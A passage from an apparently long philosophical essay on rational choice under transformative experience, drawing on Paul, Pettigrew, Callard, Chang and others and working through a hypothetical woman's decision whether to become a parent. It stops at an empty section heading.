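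Dougherty and colleagues also make a more direct attack, on step 4. They imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, in which customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Jackson's scientist reads about it in a flyer. She has no idea what happens inside, but she can rationally expect to value it and would be sensible to go in. The same holds for bad experiences. Most people don't know what extreme torture is like, but they can still rationally refuse an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

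They add that we can often tell how much an experience is worth to someone by watching them. When a dog bounds about on a beach with bright eyes and a wagging tail, we can see that it is having a good time without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

Without a reply of this kind, they argue, the same problem would arise for almost every decision. A person who accepts a date takes a small chance of becoming a parent, and so would have to put a value on parenthood before saying yes.

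In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that it could be rational to rely on testimony about the Mystery Closet, but said that big decisions are different because people vary widely in how they value the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also replied that someone who enters the closet because of its good reviews isn't choosing on the basis of what it will be like, which is how people usually want to choose whether to become parents.

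Paul agrees about the closet, and so accepts that a person can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like. She had already allowed this in the original article. Paul concedes there that Maya could use decision theory if a perfect physical duplicate of Maya had a child and then told Maya what values to put on her own outcomes, though Paul dismisses the example as science fiction. Maya would then know the value of parenthood but still not what it was like, since Paul also says that even a duplicate probably couldn't tell her that. Step 4 rules this out, so it seems to be false as a general claim. That leaves the argument from ignorance with only the practical point that real evidence about parenthood is much worse than a duplicate's report.

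Dougherty and colleagues agree with that, but don't think it has anything to do with new kinds of experience. They borrow an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like. Some philosophers think that in such cases people should settle for a range of probabilities. On this view, Maya has the ordinary problem of making an important decision with patchy evidence.

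### Imagination and reference classes

Other critics locate the problem in our imaginations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amy Kind thinks that imagining a first experience of parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting, and that a person with a good enough imagination could build up gradually from babysitting to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly has a lower opinion of how well we imagine things. In her view, we miss details that would be obvious if they occurred to us. Few people, for example, have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. We also trust our imaginations too much, so a depressed person's family may refuse to believe what they are told about depression because they think they can picture it.

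Paul has largely kept her position. In a reply to Jenann Ismael, who also defends the imagination, she writes that novels and films can make us more sympathetic to people but can't show us what their experiences are like. She invites doubters to tell a Vietnam veteran that they know what fighting there was like because they have seen a graphic film about it. The veteran would surely object, but this shows only that a film isn't enough for most viewers, which Kind and Arpaly could accept.

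In practice the two sides give similar advice. If Arpaly is right, Maya should trust her own picture of motherhood less and the testimony of mothers more. Paul also recommends giving more credence to people who have had experiences we haven't, particularly when they report suffering we can't imagine.

Sarah Moss supports Paul with a different argument, about what a person can know about herself from statistics. Suppose that half of the women who give birth describe it as miraculous. Maya might conclude that there is a 50% chance she would too. But suppose that only 10% of those who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the pain of labour, describe it that way. If a fifth of all the women decline one, then 60% of the rest must describe the birth as miraculous to make the overall figure 50%. The relevant figure for Maya is then either 10% or 60%, depending on whether she declines an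 epidural. On Moss's account, Maya doesn't know that she has a 50% chance unless she can rule out belonging to a group with a different figure.

Researchers can easily record the epidural, but they may not so easily record what makes one person flourish as a parent and another regret becoming one. Maya therefore can't be sure that the averages apply to her, however many parents they interview. This argument would work even if Kind were right about imagination. It doesn't show that Maya should ignore the averages, though, because people often have to act on probabilities they don't strictly know. Better research could also identify which traits matter. Paul allows for this, but suspects in a footnote that more evidence "will only go so far", because finding one's own group takes a kind of self-knowledge that nobody has before the experience. That seems too pessimistic if somebody else could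 measure the relevant traits.

### Choosing to find out

In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul proposes that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover who they will become. She calls this discovery revelation, and she thinks people can value it for its own sake, whether the new life turns out well or badly. Maya may not know what she would think of being a parent, but she can know now whether she wants to find out. She could then decide rationally, because she would be acting on a preference she has and understands, and authentically, because the preference is her own.

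A person could also choose not to find out what parenthood is like. Paul insists that people who choose to stay childless have not necessarily failed to see what is good for them. Someone might accept that she would be happier as a parent and still prefer to remain the person she is.

This is an attractive way to describe some decisions, but it settles them by Maya's current preferences. Her wish for discovery, or for keeping her present life, is one of these, and Paul says explicitly that people who refuse parenthood in this way are following their current preferences. The preferences of the mother she would become, who would rate parenthood at 9, count only if Maya is curious about her. That may be the right policy, but Paul assumes it without giving a reason.

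Revelation also gives no way to rank two transformative options. If Maya were choosing between having a child and joining the army, which Paul also counts as potentially transformative, either would be a revelation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnes Callard objects that Paul has no way of valuing one revelation more than another. Paul wrote in 2019 that someone in this position must choose to discover one kind of life over the other, but this only restates the problem, since Maya would need a reason to prefer one discovery. Even in her actual decision, both options may be unfamiliar. Her ratings also change if she stays childless, and Paul grants in her article that remaining childless can have effects as dramatic as having a child.

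Other critics think that revelation gets too much weight. *Choosing to be changed* objects that people who chose on the basis of revelation alone would overlook moral reasons and their practical identity, the roles and commitments they already live by. Even alongside other considerations, revelation should often count for little. A child might reasonably be hurt to learn that her parents had her to see what it would be like. The encyclopedia suggests Paul could reply that this is a moral complaint, and that it applies equally to parents who have a child to make themselves happier. That is true, but it doesn't make either motive good.

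Valuing discovery whether the experience is good or bad raises a further difficulty. A year in solitary confinement would be a revelation to almost everyone, but almost everyone would turn it down because they can tell that it would be terrible. The value of finding out therefore has to be weighed against some estimate of how good or bad the new life would be. If Maya can make that estimate for solitary confinement from what prisoners say, she can try to make it for parenthood from what parents say, but she is then relying on the testimony that revelation was supposed to let her do without.

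### An adviser who could predict

Suppose that an adviser, human or AI, knew enough about Maya and other parents to predict her reactions as accurately as her duplicate could report them. It would know which groups she belonged to, and that would deal with Moss's problem. It could tell her how much she would come to value the child and how badly she would miss her old life. If Dougherty and colleagues are right, she could rationally rely on those predictions without knowing what those experiences would be like. No adviser can do this today, and an adviser would have no testimony to learn from about a change that nobody has yet undergone. But the obstacle in Maya's case is a lack of evidence, and better evidence could reduce it.

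The remaining problem is whose preferences the predictions should serve. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, treat this as separate from the difficulty of predicting value, and ask whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences a person has beforehand. Dougherty and colleagues also consider it a real problem, though an old one. The perfect adviser could confirm every number in Maya's table, but it would still need a rule for choosing between the rows or combining them to make a recommendation. Pettigrew has proposed such a rule, but Paul rejects it because she thinks it treats a future self too much like another person.

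## Decision rules for people whose preferences will change, from 2015

Many decision theorists think Maya doesn't need a new rule, because she can use standard decision theory. In that theory, people choose by their current preferences, which can be about whole futures. Maya can compare "I have a child, come to love being a parent and stop caring much about what I care about today" with "I stay childless and become surer that I was right". If she still prefers the second after considering everything in both futures, including how she would later feel about them, she should stay childless. Villiger cites Isaacs as a defender of this position, on which a transformative decision is just a decision under great uncertainty.

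The strength of this reply depends partly on what utilities are. On the view Pettigrew calls constructivist, preferences come first and utilities are numbers that represent them. Maya's 6 and 4 would then represent what she would choose all things considered, so they would already include her concern for the parent she might become. Pettigrew accepts that a constructivist can answer him this way. But he is a realist, who thinks that people value things more or less strongly and form their preferences on that basis. He thinks this better describes how we deliberate, since new evidence usually changes our beliefs first and our preferences afterwards. A realist can agree that Maya values childlessness more than parenthood today and still ask which utilities she should use to decide.

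Another, simpler argument for the orthodox reply is that Maya is the one deciding now, so even giving the parent's wishes some weight would be her present choice. That is true, but it is equally true of someone who decides to help a stranger. The helper acts on her own concern, but her reason for helping is that the stranger needs it.

In a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, Pettigrew complained that the orthodox approach ignores the future self who "will in fact have the experiences" in question. He thought that if he knew becoming a parent would change his values, it would seem irrational to decide using only his present ones. A defender can answer that the orthodox approach lets Maya care about her future self as much as she likes. But it gives her adviser little help if she asks how much it should matter that she would be glad to be a parent,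 because it requires only that her answer fit with her other preferences.

### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew tried to give a fuller answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which came out in 2019. As Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, summarises the book, he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves" and not as a single unified person. He therefore borrows from social choice theory, which studies how to turn the preferences of many people into one decision. His rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

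$$V(a) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid a) \sum_{i} \alpha_{s,i}\, u_{s,i}(a,s)$$

As before, *a* is an option and *s* is a way the world might turn out, but *s* must now describe Maya as well as her surroundings, including what she would value at each time *i* in her life. The term *u* with subscripts *s* and *i* is how much her self at time *i* values the life she leads in *s*, and *α* is the weight given to that self. For each *s*, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The inner sum is therefore a weighted average of how much her selves value one life, and the outer sum averages over the lives she might have, weighted by how likely they are.

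The probabilities all come from Maya's present beliefs. Pettigrew doesn't average these with the beliefs of her other selves, because everyone who forms beliefs is trying to get at the truth. If she has taken account of all her evidence, including evidence about what she will later believe, her other selves have no reason to complain. Values have no such shared aim, so a person who decided for a group by her own values alone would give the other members a reason to complain. Pettigrew thinks the same holds for a group of selves.

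We can apply the rule to Maya by ignoring her past selves for the moment, giving her present self a weight of *w*, and giving whichever later self she becomes the remaining 1 − *w*. She now rates parenthood 4 and would rate it 9 as a parent, so parenthood scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*). She now rates childlessness 6 and would rate it 7 after staying childless, so childlessness scores 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*).

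| Weight on Maya now | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 9 | 7 |

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.5, and parenthood scores higher only when *w* is below 0.5. The orthodox reply corresponds to the top row, where the later selves' preferences get no weight.

So far Maya has known how she would rate parenthood after becoming a parent. If she might instead rate it either 9 or 2, and *q* is her chance of rating it 9, then at *w* = 0.3 parenthood scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (9*q* + 2(1 − *q*)), or 2.6 + 4.9*q*. Childlessness still scores 6.7, so *q* must be about 84% for parenthood to match it. Even if she gave her present self no weight, parenthood would score higher only if *q* were more than 71%.

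The adviser can estimate *q* without being able to tell Maya what parenthood is like, as with the Mystery Closet. In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) argues that if the value of an experience depends on how much a person cares about it, she only needs evidence about how she will respond.

Two numbers in Maya's original table, the parent's 2 for childlessness and the childless Maya's 3 for parenthood, no longer matter, because each later self rates only the life she actually has. A parent who would be horrified at the thought of never having had her child therefore has no more influence than one who would mind only a little. This is a sensible way to deal with later approval, though it may seem odd. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer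 at around forty, but would pose no risk if she waited three months. She would probably love the child she conceived now so much that she would be glad she hadn't waited. But if she would love a child conceived later just as much, her two possible later selves rate their own lives equally, and her present wish to avoid the cancer decides the matter for any *w* above 0.

Her present self, however, can rate a life she hasn't yet led. Pettigrew defends this with the case of Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but places little value on a half-written one. She expects to lose interest in the achievement once the book is finished. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, but it hardly seems irrational for her to start writing. Pettigrew's rule allows her to start because it counts the selves who want the finished book, even though none of them will exist when it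 is finished.

The rule also restricts how the adviser can describe the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which they both rate 0, or see a film called *Washington*. It is either a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura rates the biopic 3 and the drama −5, Noni rates them the other way round, and each is 75% confident that the film is the one she would like. Each therefore gives going out an expected value of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, so they agree to go. But if they average their ratings for each film before considering probabilities, both films get −1, and they should stay at home.

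Pettigrew prefers to average the ratings first, because Maura and Noni agree only on the surface. Maya and the parent might agree about "having a child" while picturing very different children. He concedes that his rule's answer can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, so he asks for a description that covers everything any of her selves will ever care about. That is a lot to ask, since some of what a parent cares about may never have occurred to Maya.

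### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew's requirements let Maya set *w* at 0.3 or 0.8, so they permit her either to have the child or not to. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this limits the rule's practical use. She discusses Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The right choice depends on the weights he uses, so the rule doesn't settle whether he should sign.

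The rule does exclude some choices. If the parent rated parenthood below 7, Maya couldn't justify having a child at any value of *w*, because childlessness would score higher with both her present and later selves. Burri accepts that people can use the rule as this kind of check after they have made up their minds, but she finds that role disappointing in a book that promised to help them deliberate.

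Pettigrew also discusses which weights are reasonable, though he doesn't claim that rationality requires them. He thinks people should give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to them, with more of the same memories and values. He also gives some weight to past selves whose sacrifices a person is now justly benefiting from. If Maya owed her career to years of hard work by a younger self who dreamed of having children, that dream might deserve some weight.

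Closeness changes the result in Maya's case. When she gave both possible later selves a weight of 0.7, parenthood scored 7.5 and childlessness 6.7. But the childless Maya would be much more like her present self than the parent would. Suppose she therefore keeps the childless Maya's weight at 0.7 but reduces the parent's to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for her present self. Parenthood then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, which is lower than childlessness at 6.7. In general, when the new self would be the more satisfied one, a larger change gives that self less weight and makes the change harder to justify. Burri describes this as a safeguard against abandoning our values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy. But it also favours people staying as they are, and Pettigrew had wanted to leave them some room to escape their current values.

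Burri's own counterexample is Fernanda, who wants portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. If closeness determines the weights, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that Fernanda's later values are morally better and so should get more weight, and points out that Pettigrew's framework allows this too. That seems right, but an adviser who gave her later values more weight for this reason would no longer be taking her ends as given.

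### Halving the parent's scale

All of these sums combine ratings from different selves, so they depend on the common scale assumed in Maya's table. If the adviser halves both of the parent's ratings, to 4.5 for parenthood and 1 for childlessness, the parent's preferences stay the same. But parenthood now scores 4*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*) and childlessness scores 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*), so childlessness has the higher score at every *w* from 0 to 1.

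Watching what the parent chooses wouldn't show which version is correct. Pettigrew explains the usual way of measuring utility, which comes from Frank Ramsey, and from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One asks a person to name the best and worst outcomes she can think of, and assigns those outcomes any two numbers, say 10 and 0. If she finds her life as a parent exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, parenthood gets a 9. If the best outcome were assigned 5 instead, parenthood would get 4.5, and she would accept and refuse the same gambles.

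Pettigrew rejects the zero-one rule, which sets the utility of each person's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. His objection is based on people like Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures for his loved ones. Each new torture becomes the 0 and moves other outcomes up the scale, so Michael's utility for a lemon ice cream rises although he doesn't want it any more than before.

John Harsanyi proposed using empathy to compare people's well-being. If Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well enough, she can judge whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another, and her judgements place both friends on a single scale. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, examine the tradition that grew out of this idea, which aims to answer the objection that if well-being consists in getting what one prefers,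 nobody can compare the well-being of two people. Pettigrew agrees that it may often be easier to empathise with oneself at another time than with somebody else. But the method is least reliable for the big changes that make it necessary. For example, Pettigrew isn't sure he could judge whether it would be worse to lose his job as he is now or to be a parent whose child had lost theirs.

Another approach is to look for something that both selves value equally. Jacob Ross suggested this for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, since rival theories often agree about cases in which nobody's rights are at stake. Aneri, who is thinking of joining the police, might expect to like chocolate ice cream just as much afterwards. But the value she puts on a life with chocolate ice cream in it also depends on the rest of that life, including her job, and her feelings about the job will change.

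Maya and the parent might still agree about how much better it is to live by the sea than inland. If this adds 1 point to a life on Maya's scale and half a point on the parent's, the adviser should double the parent's numbers, which undoes the halving. But their agreement doesn't determine where the zero on the parent's scale belongs. If the adviser instead subtracts 3 from both of the parent's original ratings, the parent rates parenthood 6 and childlessness −1. The gap is still 7 points, and living by the sea adds as much as before, but childlessness again wins at every *w*. A committee could ignore where one member's scale began if all its members would exist whatever it decided, because moving the scale would raise or lower every option equally. It matters here because the parent will exist only if Maya has the child, so moving the parent's scale affects only one side of the comparison.

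Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, is closely related to these attempts and tries to put the selves' utilities on a common scale. Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's rule assumes comparisons between the selves' utilities are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that these comparisons are hard to make, and leaves open whether Pettigrew's matching succeeds. Without some such method, Maya's threshold of 0.5 results from how the numbers were written down.

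Comparing how intensely the two selves feel wouldn't solve the problem. Paul sometimes suggests that the more intense an experience is, the more its value can matter, but Bykvist points out that the best wine isn't the one with the most acid, sugar and tannin. Similarly, a parent may feel everything more strongly than she used to without having a better life.

R. A. Briggs, who in 2015 was the first to raise the comparison problem for different selves, has a different view of whose preferences should count. According to the encyclopedia, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had only in another life, but gives no priority to her present ones. This explains why the parent's wishes matter if Maya has a child, and why nobody need worry about the disappointments of a parent who never existed. Pettigrew's rule has a similar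 effect, since it counts only the selves who belong to the life in question, but his closeness weights favour selves who resemble the present one, and Briggs wouldn't favour the present. Maya's choice, however, determines whether the parent's preferences or the childless Maya's will be among her actual ones. She can use Briggs's principle to work out whose wishes will matter after each choice, but she would still have to compare the two results.

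### Whether future selves are other people

Paul's other objection in 2022 was that Pettigrew treats future selves as third parties. The encyclopedia likewise says that this seems inappropriate, since transformative choices are hard because the chooser and the person who lives with the result ought to be one integrated self.

Pettigrew could reply that he borrows only the arithmetic, which doesn't make the two problems alike in other ways, and that the weights allow Maya to care much more about the parent than about a stranger. This answers part of the objection, but he also used a comparison with groups to explain why values need averaging when beliefs don't. That argument relied on a group member having a complaint if the others ignored her. Between people, such a complaint is a moral one. If the parent is simply Maya at a later time, it is less clear who would be complaining to whom, so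 Pettigrew needs another reason why prudence should take the parent into account.

The objection doesn't help the orthodox reply. If the parent is Maya, and not somebody Maya is choosing for, there is even less excuse for leaving out the parent's ratings. The choice wouldn't be easy even if future selves were third parties. The encyclopedia discusses parents who must decide early whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. These parents are clearly choosing for someone else, but they are no better placed than Maya. The child's experiences and community would depend on their decision, and the child might well be content either way.

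Paul would rather people decide whether they want the revelation of a new life than add up the views of their different selves. Villiger lists Bykvist and Stefánsson among the critics who think this puts her in a dilemma. If the value of revelation lies in what the new experience is like, Maya can't know it in advance, any more than she can know the rest of what parenthood is like. If it lies in something else, such as having a wider range of experiences, it is one more value that Paul says an unknown experience could always outweigh. Bykvist adds that few people care how it feels to make a discovery. Someone curious about durian wants to know how the fruit tastes and has no particular interest in the feeling of knowing.

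### Welfare instead of preferences

In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) emphasise that Paul's argument assumes what she sees as her culture's paradigm of rational choice, in which people decide based on what a life would be like for them. According to Villiger, they are among the philosophers who think other values are often enough to settle such choices, at least for people who aren't "texture fetishists", meaning people who care above all about how an experience feels. In his 2019 article, Bykvist mentions some of the values at stake in having a child. Maya might create someone who lives in a happy and loving relationship with her, and perhaps a new branch of the family. She would also add to carbon emissions, possibly for generations. These effects could matter even if none of her three selves gave them any weight, and no choice of *w* would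 take them into account.

Bykvist's examples are partly moral, but Sunstein (2023), in *Deciding to Opt*, argues similarly about what is good for the chooser herself. He uses "opting", Ullmann-Margalit's word for decisions that alter a person's core. His examples are becoming a monk, changing nationality, having a child and getting divorced. Because the chooser's preferences would depend on what she did, he suggests that she ask what would make her life better instead of how to satisfy her preferences. Answering that requires a view about what welfare is. Sunstein thinks that pleasure, a sense of purpose and "psychological richness" are all relevant. Psychological richness is a variety of experiences and perspectives, including ones that challenge and change what a person values.

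If this worked, it would remove two of the difficulties with Pettigrew's rule. The adviser could use one measure of how well each life would go and wouldn't have to decide how much weight to give each self. If welfare were simply pleasure, for instance, the adviser could in principle compare Maya's possible lives by how much pleasure they contained, without matching the parent's scale of preferences to anyone else's. The result might well conflict with the preferences of all three of her selves, since people can prefer a less pleasant life.

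It is less clear that an adviser who used this standard would still be serving Maya's ends. If welfare means getting what one prefers, the adviser must again decide whose preferences count. If welfare is something else, the answer depends on what Maya wants. If she wants her life to go well, whatever that involves, the adviser is helping her find out what that end amounts to. But she may also want to stay childless to do work she thinks is worthwhile even if it makes her life a little worse, and an adviser who considered only her welfare would ignore that end.

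Pettigrew's way of judging nudges stays closer to the person's own values. Thaler and Sunstein would ask whether people approve of a nudge by their own standards, whereas Pettigrew uses his weighted sum, which counts the values the nudge creates alongside those the person had before it. The weights are open to dispute, but every value in the sum is one she holds at some time. Pettigrew rejects the suggestion that all her selves ought to share a single correct set of utilities, because he thinks it requires an extreme and implausible belief in objective value. Sunstein doesn't need a belief that extreme, since he could hold that some lives are better for Maya than others without holding that every comparison has one right answer.

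Even so, someone has to choose between Sunstein's three elements when they conflict. Parenthood might give Maya more purpose and less pleasure, which she might think an obviously good trade once she was a parent but a bad one while she was childless. Psychological richness is a particularly awkward standard because it counts a change of values as a benefit in itself. It therefore gives Maya some reason to have the child regardless of how she would rate parenthood, either before or after becoming a parent. She might reasonably tell her adviser that she would rather keep the life she has than have a richer one.

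## Reasoning towards ends one does not yet have, from 2015

Every rule Maya's adviser has tried starts from a set of ratings, whether Maya's present ones, the parent's or a mixture. Agnes Callard, a philosopher in Chicago, studies how people get from one set of ratings to another. Some people who love classical music, for example, had to work at learning to love it. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard argues that such work can be rational even though the person doing it doesn't yet have the end she is working towards. If so, Maya could reason about what to want as well as how to get it.

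### Learning to love music

In an interview with Richard Marshall of the magazine *3:AM*, Callard rejects two simple accounts of how people come to care about new things. One is that other people and events shape us, which she thinks leaves out the effort many of us remember making. The other is that we decide what to care about. Callard says she would certainly have decided to become a philosopher if she had known at the start what she knows now, but she didn't really know what a philosopher was until she already was one.

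Ullmann-Margalit's account of opting and Paul's vampire story both focus on a single decision. According to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard argues against an assumption that deliberation ends in a decision to be changed and that the change then happens by itself. Callard replaces that decision with a long period of learning, which she calls aspiration.

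Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls this student Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade and wouldn't mind getting it without learning why anyone likes music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse a shortcut that brought her no closer to appreciating music. She doesn't appreciate it yet, and gets through symphonies by promising herself chocolate. She can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get out of the class.

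Jane's reason for listening to the symphony is hard to state. If she said she was listening because music is worth loving for its own sake, she would be claiming a love she doesn't have. If she said it was for the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard thinks that adding the two reasons together would describe a music lover who, oddly, was taking a music appreciation class, and proposes instead that Jane has one reason with two faces. The near face is something that appeals to Jane as she is now, such as the grade. The far face, which she only half grasps, is the value music has for the person she is trying to become.

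Callard calls this a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she writes that someone acting on such a reason is aware that her appreciation is defective and feels a need to improve it. Jane is embarrassed that grades matter to her. This distinguishes her from an ambitious person, who on Callard's definition already grasps the value of what she wants, and from a young traveller who goes to Europe to "find herself" with nothing more specific in mind.

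Callard partly disagrees with the claim that practical reason concerns only means. She uses "deliberation" for reasoning about how to satisfy the desires one has, and says that in practice she is probably a Humean about it when choosing a cereal or a school. But she thinks that aspiration is also reasoning, and that its purpose is to acquire desires. She therefore rejects internalism, roughly the view that people have reason to do only what would satisfy their current desires.

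An internalist could answer that Jane does have a relevant desire, because she wants to love music. The class is a means to satisfying this higher-order preference. Callard denies that Jane's dissatisfaction with herself is just another desire. She compares Jane to an arrow in flight, whose motion no list of its positions can capture. The comparison explains Callard's view well, but it shouldn't persuade an internalist, who can agree that Jane is changing and still explain each step by what she wants when she takes it.

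Katsafanas explains how he came to love running in this way. He used to hate it but wanted to enjoy it, partly because it got him outdoors and cleared his mind. As he got fitter, it became less unpleasant, and he discovered new things to like, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. He had sufficient reason to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. Jane can likewise say that people she respects love music and that she wants to understand why. Katsafanas thinks this is enough, since people seldom understand their goals completely.

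That seems a good explanation of why Jane goes to class. But a person who drifts may also have sufficient reason for every step. Unlike a drifter, Jane has been trying to become a music lover from the beginning, and an account of her separate steps would miss this. The internalist can include it by mentioning her higher-order preference. Callard is therefore right that Jane's grade and her chocolate don't explain everything, but it is less clear that explaining the rest requires a new kind of reason.

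### Aspiring to be a parent

Callard thinks parenthood can be an aspiration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that prospective parents often think hard about the decision and learn all they can beforehand, so the moment they go ahead is part of a longer process. Maya could spend a year helping friends with their children and trying to see what they value in being parents. If she came to rate parenthood 7 and childlessness 5, having a child would serve the ends she then had.

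Jane, however, can give up if she still finds nothing in music at the end of term, and she will have lost only some evenings. Maya can prepare for parenthood, but if Paul is right about the attachment to one's own child, she will learn the most important part after the birth, when she can't reverse her choice. Someone facing a vampire's bite could learn even less beforehand. When a change is sudden, aspiration may be more useful afterwards. A woman who became a parent by accident could still work at coming to value parenthood, but this wouldn't help anyone still deciding.

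Maya also has to want to start. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants rarely seem to want to do the thing they are learning to value, and that she doesn't make clear how their projects begin. He thinks the first impulse has to come from outside, as when somebody tries skiing and begins to enjoy it. He also doubts that Ullmann-Margalit's boring father was aspiring, because the change seems to have happened to him. In a passage Wolfson quotes, Callard concedes that aspiration can turn into "flailing" without some grip on the value.

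With ratings of 6 and 4, Maya isn't obviously aspiring to be a parent. She might instead aspire to a better version of her childless life, devoted to work whose value she is only beginning to understand. On Callard's account, she could rationally pursue either life. In the interview with Marshall, Callard describes people who see the world from two points of view so far apart that they can't add up the reasons on each side. She thinks they resolve the conflict by aspiring towards one of them. But Wolfson notes that at the end of the book Callard admits she hasn't explained how people arrive at a direction, which is a serious gap for Maya because she needs to know which direction to take.

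Callard does rule out aspiring to bad values. She regards aspiration as a way of learning what is valuable, and nobody can learn something that isn't true. A person training to be a mobster would therefore not count as an aspirant. But an adviser who took Maya's ends as given couldn't apply this test, because it requires judging which values are real. The test also wouldn't help Maya choose between two lives that were both worth living.

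### Committing to one of two good lives

Chang thinks people often face a choice between two good lives and can settle it by committing to one. She begins by distinguishing two ways a choice can be transformative. In an event-based case, something that happens after the choice changes the person. One of her examples is Mike May, who had an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. In a choice-based case, the choice itself changes the person. Chang suggests that when a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her luxurious life to volunteer in a war zone, the decision may change who she is, whatever happens to her there.

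She asks whether either kind of case conflicts with two assumptions that almost all theories of rational choice share:

1. Whether a choice is rational depends on the value of the options, or on the reasons for and against them.
2. Choosing something cannot be what gives a person a reason to choose it.

Event-based cases seem to threaten only the first assumption, since they make it hard to value the options. Chang thinks the assumption survives. May couldn't know exactly what seeing would be like, but he could have given it, say, a 50% chance of being thrilling, a 35% chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10% chance of being frightening. He had had thrilling, depressing and frightening experiences before, so he could put a rough value on each and calculate an expected utility in the usual way. He could also value things other than the experience, such as being less dependent on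 other people. Chang thinks these matter more than how the new life feels, and that the same is true of having a child.

This is a better answer to Paul than to Ullmann-Margalit. When preferences change, Chang relies on her three principles for dealing with the old and new ones. Each keeps the first assumption, but an adviser still has to choose which principle to apply.

Chang then asks how Maya's options compare at the moment of choice. If one were irrational, Maya would be like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would make him want to steer onto the rocks. Theories of rational choice can handle that case easily. If both are rational and neither is better, they could be equally good. Chang tests this by adding a part-time nanny to the option of having a child. If the two lives had been exactly equal, even this small improvement would make having a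 child the better option. But someone who was torn before the offer could reasonably still be torn after it. Chang concludes that the options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal.

A person who simply didn't know which life was better might also stay torn after being offered a nanny, so the test doesn't show by itself that Maya's options are on a par. Chang argues against some of the rival explanations elsewhere.

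If they are, Chang thinks Maya can create a reason by committing herself. Her example is a parent whose child wants a toy. One reason for the parent to buy it is that it would make the child happy. If the parent has also committed to looking after the child's needs, the commitment makes the child's wish a reason in a second way. But if the toy would be bad for the child, the commitment can't make it right to buy it. Reasons that come from a commitment can decide the matter only when the other reasons don't. Without this restriction, people could give themselves a reason to jump off a cliff just by choosing to jump.

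Maya could commit to forming a bond with a child, and then she would have most reason to become a parent. She could equally commit to something that only a childless life would give her. In either case she would have changed herself, because her reasons would no longer be on a par. If she took one option arbitrarily, Chang would say she had "plumped" for it. If she followed her friends, or acted for fear of regretting childlessness on her deathbed, Chang would say she had drifted, a wider use of the word than Ullmann-Margalit's. A commitment doesn't have to be conscious, and Chang mentions a man who thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would die for the person he has lived with for decades.

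On this account, some reasons exist only because a person has put her will behind something, so practical reason does more than find means, though it doesn't discover ends in the way Callard describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether the will can create reasons. If it can't, the first half of Chang's argument still stands, and it is favorable to instrumental advice because the standard theories she defends include ones based entirely on preferences.

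Even if Chang is right about the will, her account helps Maya only once it is clear that her options are on a par. Childlessness wins by 6 to 4 if her reasons come from her present preferences, and parenthood wins if they come from the preferences she would have as a parent. Either way, there is nothing left for a commitment to decide. Chang allows reasons to come from the value of the two lives, which might well be on a par, but an adviser limited to Maya's ends can't appeal to that. Nor does the account tell Maya which commitment to make. Chang would answer that once the merits of the options fail to settle the choice, it is a mistake to keep looking for reasons. This may be true, and some people would find it a relief, but the adviser would have nothing more to contribute.

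Chang's kind of transformation also differs from the one that made Maya's decision difficult. Chang thinks someone who commits to a beach holiday over an equally tempting mountain retreat becomes, to a small extent, "a beach person". The holiday needn't change anything else that person wants. A parent's new preferences, by contrast, come largely from what happens after the birth. Maya's commitment at thirty-eight might still matter to her then, but making the commitment doesn't guarantee that.

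### Ends that outlast the choice

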